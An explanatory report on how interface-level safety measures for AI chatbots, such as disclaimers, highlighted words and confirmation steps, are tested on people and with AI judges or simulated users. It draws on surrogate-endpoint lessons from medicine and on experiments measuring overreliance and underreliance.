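# Testing interface-level safety measures on people and with AI graders

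## Safety measures in the interface and the two ways of testing them

An interface-level safety intervention is a change to what users of an AI system see or must do, meant to prevent harm without changing the model's underlying answer. Common examples are warning banners, highlighted text, confirmation steps and forced pauses. These measures work only if people notice them and then act differently. The direct way to test this is to watch people use the interface, which takes time, money and volunteers. The cheaper way is to have an AI model grade the design or play the part of the user.

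*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes a study in which people put medical questions to a simulated voice assistant. In one question, the speaker takes a blood thinner and wants something for a headache. The reply, which the researchers copied from a commercial assistant, lists common anti-inflammatory painkillers such as Advil and Aleve, as well as aspirin. These drugs raise the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, and clinicians had judged the advice harmful.

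Later chatbots have made errors just as serious. In tests reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a July 2026 case whose plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism.

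If a text chatbot gives the painkiller answer, a designer who cannot fix the model can still add a disclaimer in the footer, highlight the sentence that names the drugs, or make the user click a button before the answer appears.

### Layout, emphasis and interaction steps

The footer's layout determines which messages appear on the page, where, how large and for how long. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that placement, formatting and signal words all influence whether a warning gets attention. A reader who notices the warning must still understand it and act on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer of this type, a fixed sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information" that followed every answer. A fixed sentence is very easy to build, but it doesn't help the reader tell a bad answer from a good one.

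Emphasis singles out part of the answer. Bo and colleagues also built a version of this. They recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. They coloured tokens red if the probability was below about 37% (a log probability of −1), and a lighter pink if it was between about 37% and 61% (−1 to −0.5). A low probability means the model might easily have used another word at that point, not that the claim is false. If the model assigns a high probability to the word "aspirin", that word stays unmarked even if it is wrong, and the colour may fall on words that matter less.

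Interaction steps change what the user has to do before continuing. Designers call the added effort friction, and a single click adds only a little. Stronger versions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, hold back the AI's recommendation or make users commit to a judgement before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these have reduced bias in some decision tasks but not in others. On the painkiller page, users might have to answer "What would you take?" before anything is displayed.

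These changes leave the wording of the answer as it is. Training the model to ask about other medicines, or to sound less certain, is a change to the model itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between model-level and system-level mitigations. The distinction matters for testing because, if the text and the page change together, testers can't tell which change caused any effect.

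The distinction between interface measures and the model's own behavior is not always clear. A disclaimer, for example, may come from the model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice of 41 models, found that 11% of answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included one less than 2% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so 91% of the time, so a designer who wants the warning on every page would need to put it in the interface. Bo and colleagues also tested an "implicit answer", which argues for an option without naming it. This slows the reader down much as friction does, but it does so by rewriting the answer.

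### How a model judge works

A model judge is an AI model that a tester prompts to score a design or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full prompts used in the study. For a single score, the model receives a question and an answer, with instructions to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For a pairwise choice, it compares two answers and names the better one or declares a tie.

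Comparing designs in pairs takes only three comparisons for the footer, the highlighting and the click, but 190 for twenty variants. Scoring each design separately avoids that growth, but it may miss a small difference between two good designs, and Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. Pairwise judges sometimes favour an option because of its position in the prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore recommends running every pair in both orders, and calling a tie or asking a person when the verdict flips.

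What the judge is given matters more for interfaces than for text. *Curbside Chatbots* used a model to read 35,055 chatbot answers, more than most teams could have people read. But a judge that reads only the chatbot's words can't compare the three painkiller designs, because the words are by definition the same in all three, so it must also be given the page. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave its judges the user's request and each page's source code, plus a screenshot if the model could read images, and asked them to score functionality, visual quality, code quality and interactivity. It also tried an agent that operated the live page, with separate components to plan the checks, carry them out and summarize the results. A single screenshot is enough to show a footer or a highlight, but showing a required click properly takes the live page or a sequence of screenshots.

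Researchers can also ask AI graders questions closer to those a designer would ask a customer. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of interfaces and had them rate nine statements from 1 to 7, including that the interface looks easy to use and that it appears trustworthy.

Teams use AI graders because they have too few researchers. Luera and colleagues cite a report of one researcher for every five designers, which leaves many designs untested. They paid $75 for 500 human evaluations of a single screen, and $2,250 for all thirty screens. A model can evaluate a screen quickly and at low cost, and the team can run the same prompt again after each revision. In studies with people, time and preparation can be a greater burden than participants' fees. Bo and colleagues paid 400 people a base rate of $1.28 each, or $512 in all. Bean and colleagues needed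 nearly eight weeks to collect their data, after seven doctors had written and checked the medical scenarios and their answers.

Model judges first became popular for grading text. Zheng and colleagues were the first to study them systematically, using open-ended chat answers. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists two other projects from the same year as Zheng's study: G-Eval, which used GPT-4 with written criteria to grade generated text, and AlpacaFarm, which simulated human preferences for use in training models. In this work, the model did a human rater's job of reading text and judging its quality, so nobody had to measure what a reader did afterwards.

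### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is an AI model told to act or answer as a person using the interface would. It produces behaviour that the tester can count, whereas a model judge gives an opinion of the design.

Bean and colleagues set up medical conversations this way. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and two questions to answer about which health service it needed and which conditions it had considered. Their prompt began "You are a patient. You do not have any medical knowledge." They also instructed it to stay in character, invent no symptoms and use a layperson's words. Software then passed messages between this "patient" and the chatbot under test until the patient answered both questions. They ran each of ten scenarios ten times with each of three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

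To test the painkiller page, the tester would also have to show the simulated user the screen. The prompt might describe a 67-year-old on a blood thinner who has a headache, and let the simulated user scroll, click, ask another question, call a pharmacist or take the aspirin. Software would carry out each action and return the new screen. After a hundred runs of each design, the tester could compare how often the simulated user took the aspirin.

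### How a test on people works

A human-subject evaluation measures what real people do or understand when they use the interface. A randomised experiment gives the clearest answer about a design. The experimenter assigns each participant to a design by chance, gives everyone the same task and compares the results. If users could choose whether to switch the highlighting on, careful users would probably do so more often, and the effects of their care would look like effects of the highlighting. Random assignment spreads careful and careless people across the groups, so with enough participants, a difference in outcome beyond what luck would produce must come from the design.

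That difference is the treatment effect. For a yes-or-no outcome it is a subtraction:

treatment effect = share of people who do X with the new design − share who do X with the old one

In an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, each of 32 people met four assistants in random order, two that spoke a disclaimer and two that did not. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without one (6%), an effect of about 23 percentage points. This is an effect on what people said they would do, since the headache and the pills were hypothetical. Across all 128 trials, participants chose to follow the harmful advice 54 times.

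Bean and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a scenario and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers compared each choice with the answer three doctors had agreed on.

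Bo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure reliance. Participants answered a hard question alone, saw advice from the AI in one of four randomly assigned formats, and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. The experimenters deliberately mixed good and bad advice, because a study in which the AI is always wrong can favor a design that merely discourages people from relying on the AI.

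### Overreliance and underreliance

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. The two can come apart: in the experiments behind *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without reliably making them less susceptible to its advice. Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure:

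overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs shown

The counts below are invented, so they do not show how well these designs perform. Each design appears with 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

| Design | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60 | 10 | 60% | 10% |
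| Doubtful sentence highlighted | 40 | 12 | 40% | 12% |
| Click before the answer | 40 | 30 | 40% | 30% |
| Alarming full-screen warning | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The full-screen warning scores perfectly on overreliance because it frightens people into rejecting everything the chatbot says. They never take the aspirin, but they also ignore the chatbot when it correctly sends them to hospital. The highlighting and the click score the same on overreliance, but the click does so partly by putting people off good advice. This pattern is realistic, since Bo and colleagues found that their interventions tended to reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike.

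The effect of this on the total number of mistakes depends on how often the chatbot is right. If nine answers in ten are right, the plain page leads to 15 mistakes per 100 answers (6 wrong answers accepted and 9 right ones rejected). The click leads to 31 and the full-screen warning to 90. The highlighting leads to just under 15, barely better than the plain page. These totals give every mistake the same weight, although a bleed is much worse than an untreated headache. A team may reasonably accept more underreliance to prevent a bleed, but it has to measure both overreliance and underreliance to know what tradeoff it is making.

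Combining the two measures into one number can hide an increase in how often people reject good advice. Bo and colleagues also report a ratio, the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. On the invented counts, the click raises this ratio from 1.5 (90 ÷ 60) to 1.75 (70 ÷ 40), which looks like an improvement, although people now reject three times as many right answers. The ratio is undefined for the full-screen warning because the rate of following bad advice is zero.

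Experimenters also have to choose what to count. Bo and colleagues left out cases where a participant's first answer already matched the advice, since such agreement may not be reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer is often partly right, so people may accept one sentence and reject the next. Experimenters then have to decide whether to score the whole answer or each claim.

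Suppose that a test on people had produced the table above. Highlighting would have a treatment effect of minus 20 points on overreliance and would raise underreliance by 2 points. A model judge that gave the highlighting 8 out of 10 and the click 6 would have picked the better design, but its scores would not show the size of the effect. Simulated users do produce a percentage, but they might show a drop of 50 points. That result would identify the better design but greatly overstate the effect, and a team that believed it might decide it could do without other precautions. A designer choosing between two shades of red may only need to know which works better, but someone deciding whether a medical chatbot is safe enough to release also needs to know the size of the effect. Evidence on any proxy, meaning any cheaper measurement used in place of the human outcome, therefore has to show whether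 it picks the same design as a test on people and whether it finds the same size of effect.

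## What a safety test must measure and what a model's grade measures

A test on people measures how many of them acted differently because of a warning. A model judge's grade instead describes the page, and it depends on how the model processed that page and what instructions the tester wrote.

Let Y(d) be the share of users who act safely with design d. On the painkiller page, this is the share who check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking anything. Let S(d) be the grade that a judge gives the same design. A safety test has to estimate the treatment effect τ_Y, the change in Y from the old design to the new one. A judge's grades give only τ_S, the matching change in S.

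Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, uses these symbols to ask when a company can release a change to an AI product based on automated grades alone, without an A/B test (a randomised experiment on the product's live users). The units don't match, because τ_Y is in percentage points of people and τ_S is in points on a scale that the tester chose. The two also can't be matched person by person, because the grade belongs to the page rather than to any user. A doctor, by contrast, can record a patient's blood pressure and later record whether the same patient had a heart attack.

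Most checks on model judges don't address this gap. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters, which shows that the two had similar opinions of a text. Schultzberg separates that kind of agreement from the claim a designer needs, which is that changes in the grade predict changes in what users do. A judge could match the raters on every answer and still fail to predict those changes, because the raters weren't the users whose behavior the designer wants to predict.

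### The steps between a page and a safe action

A warning has several chances to fail before it changes anything. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, drew up a checklist of them for computer security, building on an older model from research on warnings. In shortened form, a person has to notice the message, understand it, believe it, act on it, and go on acting on it after seeing it many times. For a single exposure, the shares multiply:

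share who change course = share who notice × share of those who understand × share of those who believe × share of those who then act

If only 10% of people notice a footer, no wording can get more than 10% of people to act on it. The formula is a simplification because, as Cranor cautions, people may skip or repeat steps. For example, someone can back out of a pop-up without reading it.

A judge's situation differs most from a user's when it comes to noticing things. Cranor cites studies in which some people had never noticed the lock icon in their web browser, and an eye-tracking study in which most didn't even look for it. They were using the browser to do something else, whereas a judge has no other task. A judge given only the transcript doesn't see the layout. One given the page code would have to work out from the style rules that the footer is small, grey and off the bottom of the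 screen. A screenshot shows the layout directly, but the prompt tells the model to inspect it. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of AI and human reviewers of app designs, points out that people have trouble seeing small visual differences and often suffer overload towards the end of a review, while models are probably good at picking up details such as inconsistent font sizes. This helps a model find flaws but is a handicap in predicting what users will notice, because a footer that the model picks up every time may be one that hardly anybody sees.

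Model judges are better placed to assess understanding, because jargon and long sentences appear in the text. But a model trained on a lot of pharmacology may rate "NSAIDs are contraindicated with anticoagulants" as clear even if a reader doesn't understand it. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simulated users show "superhuman" knowledge, and that just prompting them to act human works poorly. Cranor also counts knowing what to do next as part of understanding, and a reader may realize that the answer could be wrong without knowing whom to ask.

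Whether people believe a warning depends partly on their past experience with it. Cranor notes that users take an indicator less seriously if it has given false alarms before. Someone whose chatbot has been right about forty small ailments, each time above the same disclaimer, may have learned to discount that disclaimer, while an AI grader starts without that history.

People have to make an effort to act on a safety message, but a model judging the message does not. The person with the headache may face a closed pharmacy and a long wait on the phone, with the aspirin already in the cupboard. Cranor expects people to ignore a security message if they care more about avoiding delay than about the risk. Models acting as simulated users do have to carry out tasks, but they don't get tired or impatient. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), models completed more tasks than people did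 and reported fewer navigation problems. When people were unsure, they looked at several options, whereas the models went straight to the most likely one. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) adds that models tend to choose labels that resemble the wording of the task, so their clicks can predict what the designer intended better than what users do. A simulated user asked to check a medicine's safety would probably click a button marked "Check this medicine is safe", even if many people would not.

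Habituation is the decline in attention to a message as people see it repeatedly, and Cranor lists it among the reasons users overlook security indicators. A judge normally grades each page in a fresh prompt, so the fiftieth exposure is identical to the first. A tester can write "the user has seen this fifty times" into the prompt, but the model then has to predict the effect of repetition from that description. Cranor also warns that frequent interruptions over small risks may teach people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. A new pop-up could therefore lead users to ignore a serious warning on a page that the judge never receives.

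### How a better grade can go with a worse result

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer is choosing between two safety measures for the painkiller page. One is a thorough warning below the answer, with the names of the drugs, an explanation of the bleeding risk and a phone number to call. The other is a blunt prompt that covers the answer and reads "Are you on a blood thinner?" The judge gives the warning 9 out of 10 and the prompt 6. Here, to "heed" a message means to understand it, believe it and act on it.

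| Design | Judge's grade | Notice it | Heed it, among those who notice | Change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough warning | 9 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Blunt prompt, when new | 6 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Blunt prompt, after many repeats | 6 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

When both designs are new, the prompt changes the behaviour of more than twice as many people as the warning, although the prompt's grade is three points lower. The grades are still a reasonable description of the two messages, because the warning changes the behaviour of 60% of the people who notice it, compared with 30% for the prompt. A judge instructed to inspect each page effectively grades the designs as if everybody noticed them.

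After many repeats, the share of people who notice the prompt falls to 40% and the two designs work equally well. The grade stays at 6 because the page hasn't changed. If the share fell to 30%, only 9% of people would change course, and the warning would work better unless people had also got used to it. A single-session test on people would also have missed this decline.

The reversal depends on how many people notice the warning. If 45% had noticed it, the warning would have worked as well as the new prompt, and above that the judge would have picked the right design. The example shows that a grade and a behavioural result can rank designs in opposite orders, but not how often this happens. A real test would also need to count underreliance, since a prompt over every answer may discourage some people from following good advice.

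### What medicine learned about substitute measurements

Medical researchers have long had the same problem. Measuring whether a treatment reduces deaths takes years and thousands of patients, so they often measure something quicker, such as tumour growth or blood pressure. They call the quicker measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome they care about the true endpoint.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a misleading surrogate. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and certain drugs suppress them. CAST first confirmed that drug treatment could suppress patients' irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patients to the drugs or a placebo. Two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed irregular beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of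 the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways it can arise, each with a counterpart on the painkiller page. First, the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when a longer and clearer warning earns a better grade but pushes the pharmacist's number off the screen. Second, another factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. If careful companies write clear warnings and also attract careful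 users, high grades will go with safe behaviour across existing products even if the warnings have no effect. Third, the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and affect the outcome in others. Clearer wording may help readers who would have rung the pharmacist anyway, while the extra length makes readers in a hurry stop reading.

So a correlation between grades and safe behaviour isn't enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard, under which a test that finds no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. In simplified notation, with x for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome, Prentice's working criteria are:

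P(Y | S, x) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The upper line requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. If the surrogate is blood pressure, for example, a doctor who knows the patient's blood pressure should not be able to predict the outcome any better by learning which drug the patient took. The lower line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

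For a judge's score, the capture condition means that any two designs with the same grade must lead the same share of people to act safely. The invented prompt fails this even without a second design, because its grade stays at 6 while the share of people who act safely falls from 27% when it is new to 12% later. A score could meet the condition in a narrower setting, such as a comparison of five wordings of one footer in the same place and type. Roughly the same share of people will notice each wording, so a grade for clarity may track behaviour quite well. Prentice similarly argues that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparing blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. Validating a judge on footer wordings therefore doesn't show that it is valid for choosing between a footer and a pop-up.

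Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any surrogate would meet this standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for writing up trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A more practical approach is to check across many trials whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. Schultzberg applies this approach to AI grades, treating each past product change as a trial. A company collects changes for which it has both τ_S and τ_Y, estimates how closely the two are related, and releases a new change based on its grade alone only if the chance of a zero or negative effect on users is below a chosen limit.

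That limit can be hard to meet even with a good proxy. Schultzberg describes a hypothetical company with a customer-support chatbot, where the effect of changes on grades explains 60% of the variation in their effect on users. With a limit of 10%, the company could release 14% of changes on grades alone and drop another 6%. The remaining 80% would need an A/B test.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline changes from the news site Upworthy, where GPT-4o-mini had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The clarity ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. A clear headline doesn't necessarily make people want to click, and Schultzberg acknowledges that a judge asked to predict clicks might do better. But a designer who asks a judge whether a warning is clear, and hopes that people will therefore heed it, is also assuming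 that clarity predicts behavior.

A judge's errors can make an improvement look like a decline. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a change raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the good outputs from the old version but only 87% of those from the new one, and wrongly passes 5% of the bad outputs from both. It therefore passes 58.55% of the old outputs and 58.30% of the new. Grading more outputs would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the judge's bias. A judge that marked all pop-ups down slightly, regardless of merit, would cause the same problem for a designer.

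### Predicting behaviour without sharing it

A model may still be able to do the job. It doesn't need human eyesight or impatience to predict what people will do if it has learned the regularities in their behavior, just as an actuary doesn't need to drive to estimate how many drivers will crash next year. Its training text may well include decades of research on warnings, and a tester can ask it to forecast what share of hurried users will read a footer on their fiftieth visit, instead of asking it to grade the footer. An answer such as "about 5%" would take account of both noticing and habituation, though the model experiences neither. Developers can also train models on records of what people did. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with agents that operate software, drawing on a theory of users as boundedly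 rational, meaning they do the best they can within limits such as attention and memory.

This reply seems right but incomplete. The list of things a judge lacks gives reasons to expect errors and places to look for them, but it doesn't show whether the errors are large. Human experts who review a screenshot have also been told to look at it, and that alone doesn't make their advice worthless. The argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the proxy. Actuaries can check their tables against records of past crashes, and a model's forecasts about warnings need a similar check against data from people.

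Running an AI judge again, or asking several models, doesn't measure how people behave. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) found that differently configured judges agreed with each other far more than with real A/B test results.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a more useful check. The tester measures the target outcome, which is expensive to collect, on a small sample and uses it to convert the judge's scores into predictions of that outcome. The tester then checks the conversion on a small sample from each new version. If it no longer holds, the tester recalibrates or declines to report an absolute figure. Landesberg and Narayan tried this on five versions of a chatbot and 4,961 prompts. With the target outcome available for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time. The check also flagged a deliberately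 unhelpful version, whose converted scores were too high. The target outcome was a grade from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't show that judges can predict outcomes in people. For the painkiller page, the small sample would have to consist of users.

### Right direction, right ranking and right size

How much checking a proxy needs depends on how the designer will use it. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, distinguish two uses. A proxy used for screening must rank conditions correctly, while one used as a substitute for measuring effects must also correctly estimate how far each condition is from the baseline. An easier standard requires only that the proxy can tell a helpful change from a harmful one.

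Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some people would check with a pharmacist even on the plain page, and that the 12 and 27 points from the earlier example are increases over that baseline. A third design adds a "medically reviewed" badge, which reassures people and reduces checking by 5 points.

| | Thorough warning | Blunt prompt | Reassuring badge | What the proxy gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
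| Effect on people | +12 | +27 | −5 | |
| Proxy A | +30 | +20 | −10 | Direction |
| Proxy B | +40 | +70 | −20 | Direction and ranking |
| Proxy C | +11 | +29 | −4 | Direction, ranking and approximate size |

Proxy A is good enough for deciding to leave the badge off the page, which makes it better than no test. But when effects are small, even their direction can be difficult to get right. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the risk of a wrong sign depends on the size of the true effects as well as on how strongly the two measurements correlate, so a strongly correlated surrogate can still mislead about a treatment that has very little effect.

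Proxy B would also let a team with twenty variants choose the best two or three to test on people. A pairwise judge can do this without producing effect sizes, but it should compare the new designs with the plain page as well as with each other. Otherwise it may rank three harmful designs correctly without showing that the team should use none of them.

Only Proxy C could replace the test on people in a release decision, and only if the baseline is also accurate. If 15% of people check with a pharmacist on the plain page, a warning that raises that share by 12 percentage points leaves 73% who don't check, but if 80% already check, the same increase leaves only 8%.

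## Controlled experiments on warnings, emphasis and added steps

Researchers who study warnings and highlighting usually prepare the AI's answers in advance, some right and some wrong, and randomly assign only how they are presented. They also choose the AI's error rate, and many set it at about 50%. Few users would tolerate that rate in a real product, but it gives the researchers enough right and wrong answers to study.

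To see whether a design helps people tell good advice from bad, and doesn't just make them suspicious of all of it, it is useful to subtract:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Discrimination equals 100% minus overreliance minus underreliance. Someone who accepts every answer scores zero, and so does someone who rejects every answer. In the invented painkiller example, discrimination was 30 points for both the plain answer and the click.

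### Disclaimers, coloured words and unstated conclusions

Bo and colleagues compared a plain answer with their fixed disclaimer, red and pink highlighting, and implicit answer, which leaves the conclusion unstated. About 100 American crowd workers saw each design. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas were in one glass jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856).

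The jar task needs its own measure of reliance, because people can move part of the way towards the AI's number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A person who guesses 300, sees an estimate of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. In the table below, anyone who moved more than halfway to the estimate counts as following the advice. Advice on the jars counts as right if following it would have improved the person's own guess.

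| Design | LSAT: overreliance | LSAT: underreliance | LSAT: discrimination | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance | Jars: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 56% | 34% | 10 | 61% | 20% | 19 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 | 53% | 26% | 21 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 14 | 58% | 20% | 22 |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 21 | 45% | 55% | 0 |

With the plain answer, people could hardly tell good LSAT advice from bad. Averaged across all four designs, people got 36.0% of the questions right on their own (guessing would give 20%) and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was right.

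Highlighting reduced overreliance on the LSAT by 18 percentage points but increased underreliance by 14. Only the reduction was statistically significant, but each figure comes from roughly 100 answers at most, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right nine times in ten, highlighting would raise the number of wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI from 36 to 47 per 100, and the disclaimer would lower it to about 30. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, since people may follow an AI more readily if they know it is usually right.

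Surprisingly, the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake on the LSAT, even though it was a fixed sentence. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. But they tested each design's effect on their reliance ratio (good advice followed against bad) four times, once on the LSAT and three times on the jars with different cut-offs. Of those twelve tests, only the one for the disclaimer on the LSAT was significant (p = .04). One such result in twelve could well be luck, and on the jars the disclaimer barely changed discrimination.

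The implicit answer worked badly on the jars. Bo and colleagues had removed the last step of the AI's calculation, so participants had to do a sum to find the number it was recommending. Many apparently didn't do it. Participants followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. On a looser count, which treats any movement towards the AI's number as following it, underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. Relative to their time on the original question, these participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given the plain answer, but the extra time didn't make them better at judging it.

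Across the four LSAT groups, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the AI's advice than after a right one.

### General warnings and specific ones

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with inaccurate AI answers and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used the AI's diagnostic advice. In another, countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they had read.

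Results were more promising for warnings that identified where errors were likely. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of the kinds of case where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three domains. The equivalent on the painkiller page would be a warning that the assistant often overlooks the other medicines someone is taking. To write that warning, the designer would first have to test the model separately to learn how it fails.

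A notice can also change behaviour without describing the AI's output well. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short personal pieces with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", which the researchers obtained by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international values survey. Seeing these values reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. Most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values on the chart, so the notice probably worked by changing how people thought about the AI rather than by pointing to anything in the suggestions.

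The simpler chart was the one that made people's writing more distinctive, although Gao and colleagues had expected a chart that set the AI's values beside the participant's own to work even better. The experiment can't show whether people became better judges of the suggestions, because there is no right or wrong way to describe your favourite food.

### Which words to mark

Highlighting had disappointing results in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but it reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, from which they took part of their method. In the earlier experiment, people researched cars with an AI search tool that sometimes gave incorrect product information, and colour-coded marks showed which parts of the answer were uncertain.

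The tasks may explain the difference. Someone comparing two cars often needs a single figure, so a mark on that figure shows what to look up. An LSAT argument can go wrong in its reasoning even if no single word is doubtful, so a pink word gives a participant nothing in particular to check. Bo and colleagues also gave participants a key to the colours without explaining that the colours came from word probabilities.

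The choice of which tokens to highlight can also matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting in AI-written code, one marking the tokens the model had been least likely to write and the other marking the tokens a programmer was most likely to change. Highlighting likely edits helped programmers, but highlighting unlikely tokens did no better than no highlighting. A model naming a variable might have dozens of acceptable options, each with a low probability, and none would need changing. Bo and colleagues, who had used the model's own probabilities, mention edit probability as an alternative that may be easier to interpret.

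This makes it hard to grade a design from a screenshot. Both versions show code with some coloured words, and the colours, legend and layout could be the same in each. They differ in whether the colours fall on the places where people need to look, and to assess that, a grader would have to work out which parts of the code were wrong.

### How an answer words its doubt

A designer can also express the doubt in words by starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This is close to the border between an interface change and a model change, because software could add the phrase to a finished answer without changing the recommendation, but a user would read it as the AI's own words.

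Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of uncertainty on 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and a fourth group worked without it. For one group, half of the AI's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, while another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but".

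The first-person phrases made people agree with the AI less often and get more questions right. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. The experiment doesn't firmly establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", because one result can be significant and another not even when the true effects are close. Still, it would be risky for a designer to treat the two phrases as interchangeable because they give readers almost the same information.

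The researchers had attached the phrases at random, so an answer that expressed uncertainty was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one, and the phrases couldn't have helped by identifying the bad answers. More likely, they led people to check the answers, which participants could do using the rest of the internet. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the researchers asked people not to consult outside sources, so a prompt to be careful could not help as much.

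The exact wording of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". As expected, people generally relied more on answers that sounded more confident. The surprising 16-point gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may not be real. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap would be only four responses.

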